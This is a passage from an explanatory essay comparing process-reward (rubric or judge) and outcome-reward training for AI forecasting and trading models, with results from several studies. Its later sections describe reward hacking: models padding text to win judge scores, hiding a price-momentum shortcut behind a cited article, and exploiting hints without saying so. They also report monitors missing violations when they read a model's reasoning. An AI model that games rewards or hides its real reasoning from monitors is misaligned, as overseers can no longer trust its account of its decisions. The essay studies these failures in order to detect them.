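| Untrained, with summaries | – | 0.193 |
| Trained on demonstrations | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Rubric reward with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
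| Rubric reward with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came from the summaries and demonstrations, before PPO training with the rubric reward. PPO then reduced the error by 0.015. That gain could easily be luck, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.013 if two models' squared errors on the same question typically differ by 0.15. On ForecastBench, PPO reduced the error by 0.041, about four times what chance would typically produce, which is good evidence that rewarding the process can improve forecasts of world events.

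Confidence also became more reliable. All 26 of the PPO model's Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct. But in another set-up, the model kept all its text, had no demonstrations and received one score for the whole attempt. With the same rubric, PPO lowered accuracy on Polymarket from 69.8% to 65.1%, while GRPO raised it to 73.8%.

To justify the rubric, Chai and colleagues checked 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions for reasoning errors. Attempts with errors were correct about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning. The result could also mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy, in which case penalizing them wouldn't help. With only 30 outcomes, however, a real difference in accuracy of ten or twenty percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

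This also matters for their proof that, if the rubric is calibrated, scoring each segment gives the same average update as scoring the final outcome, with less noise. A calibrated rubric's score equals the average final reward to expect from that point, as a perfect critic's would. But AURA's critic learned its predictions from actual rewards, while the rubric reflects its designers' view of good forecasting. If flawed and sound attempts were equally accurate, a rubric that penalized the flaws wouldn't be calibrated for accuracy.

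### What outcome rewards can teach about research

The main results don't compare the rubric with an outcome reward under the same conditions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough contrast, with a similar model trained only on outcomes. The model forecast 2,113 Polymarket questions after searching the web, and received a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its probability.

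Training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. Searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, which the researchers attribute to better use of evidence. An outcome reward can therefore change how a model does research, even without a judge.

The forecasts themselves were still poor. The trained model's average squared error was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250. The market price scored 0.189. The questions were difficult because the researchers had excluded those with a market price near 0% or 100%.

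One of their printed examples also shows how an outcome reward can favour bad research. The question, dated June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and listed as an uncertainty whether he would change his approach if elected in 2024, although that election was long over. It forecast 20%, which would have earned 0.96 out of 1 because the meeting didn't happen. A judge that read the research could have caught the mistake about the date.

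### Less noise but more bias

The main advantage of a process reward is that it can distinguish good from bad reasoning with far fewer examples than an outcome reward. Suppose half of a model's forecasts use sound reasoning and are right 53% of the time, while the rest are guesses that are right 50% of the time. Detecting that difference from outcomes, at two standard errors, takes about 4,400 independent forecasts. If a judge approves 70% of the sound arguments and 30% of the others, about 20 judged answers are enough.

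A process reward is also available immediately, so a developer can train on today's news without waiting ten days for the return. Using today's news helps prevent leakage because the outcome isn't known yet. With older news, knowledge of the outcome may lead the judge to rate an argument more highly because the share later rose.

However, a judge may reward persuasive text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models can earn process rewards by writing more, or by writing plausible steps that make no progress. Trading-R1's reward for quotations and sources was an extreme case, because it checked only their format. In Chai and colleagues' rubric experiment, the average response grew from 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. The extra text may have been useful, since the forecasts improved, but GRPO added more text than PPO and improved the forecasts less.

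Market luck averages out over enough trades, but a judge's bias toward confident or detailed writing doesn't, because it affects every answer. More training therefore pushes the model further toward that style, much as more training on excess returns pushes it further toward high-beta shares.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because a correct answer earns the same reward however the model found it. It recommends adding process penalties to the outcome reward.

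A developer can check the judge against market outcomes before training with it. If high-scoring analyses are followed by better returns than low-scoring ones, across several thousand independent outcomes, the judge is measuring something useful to a trader. This is still slow, but each judge needs only one check before training and another afterward, in case the model has learned to get higher scores without producing better analyses. A reliable judge could also remove some of the lucky guesses that enter fine-tuning data when developers keep only successful rollouts.

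### Hidden shortcuts

Rewarding or penalizing written reasoning can also make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. A model penalized for writing that it is taking a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, so a drop in mentioned shortcuts wouldn't show that the model was taking fewer of them. According to Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal so that the written reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

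Trade-R1's judge could lead a model to hide a shortcut. Suppose a model buys a share mainly because its price rose throughout the training period. If the model gives this as its reason, the judge scores it low because the day's news doesn't support it. The model can raise its score by citing a favourable article instead, without changing the trade. The Chinese returns were nearly identical with and without the judge, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

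Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on tasks where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a high reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited a hint without mentioning it. When the researchers first trained the model to acknowledge hints that influenced it, the figure was 6%. Similar training might teach a trading model to say when it is relying on a share's past performance, provided no judge later penalizes it for saying so.

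Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British test in which a monitoring model missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the decision changes. If a model recommends buying the pump maker and cites growing orders, a developer can delete or reverse the passage about orders and run the model again. A model that still buys as often probably wasn't relying on that passage, however well its analysis matched the news. The developer doesn't need a judge or a later price, and can repeat the test on thousands of past recommendations.
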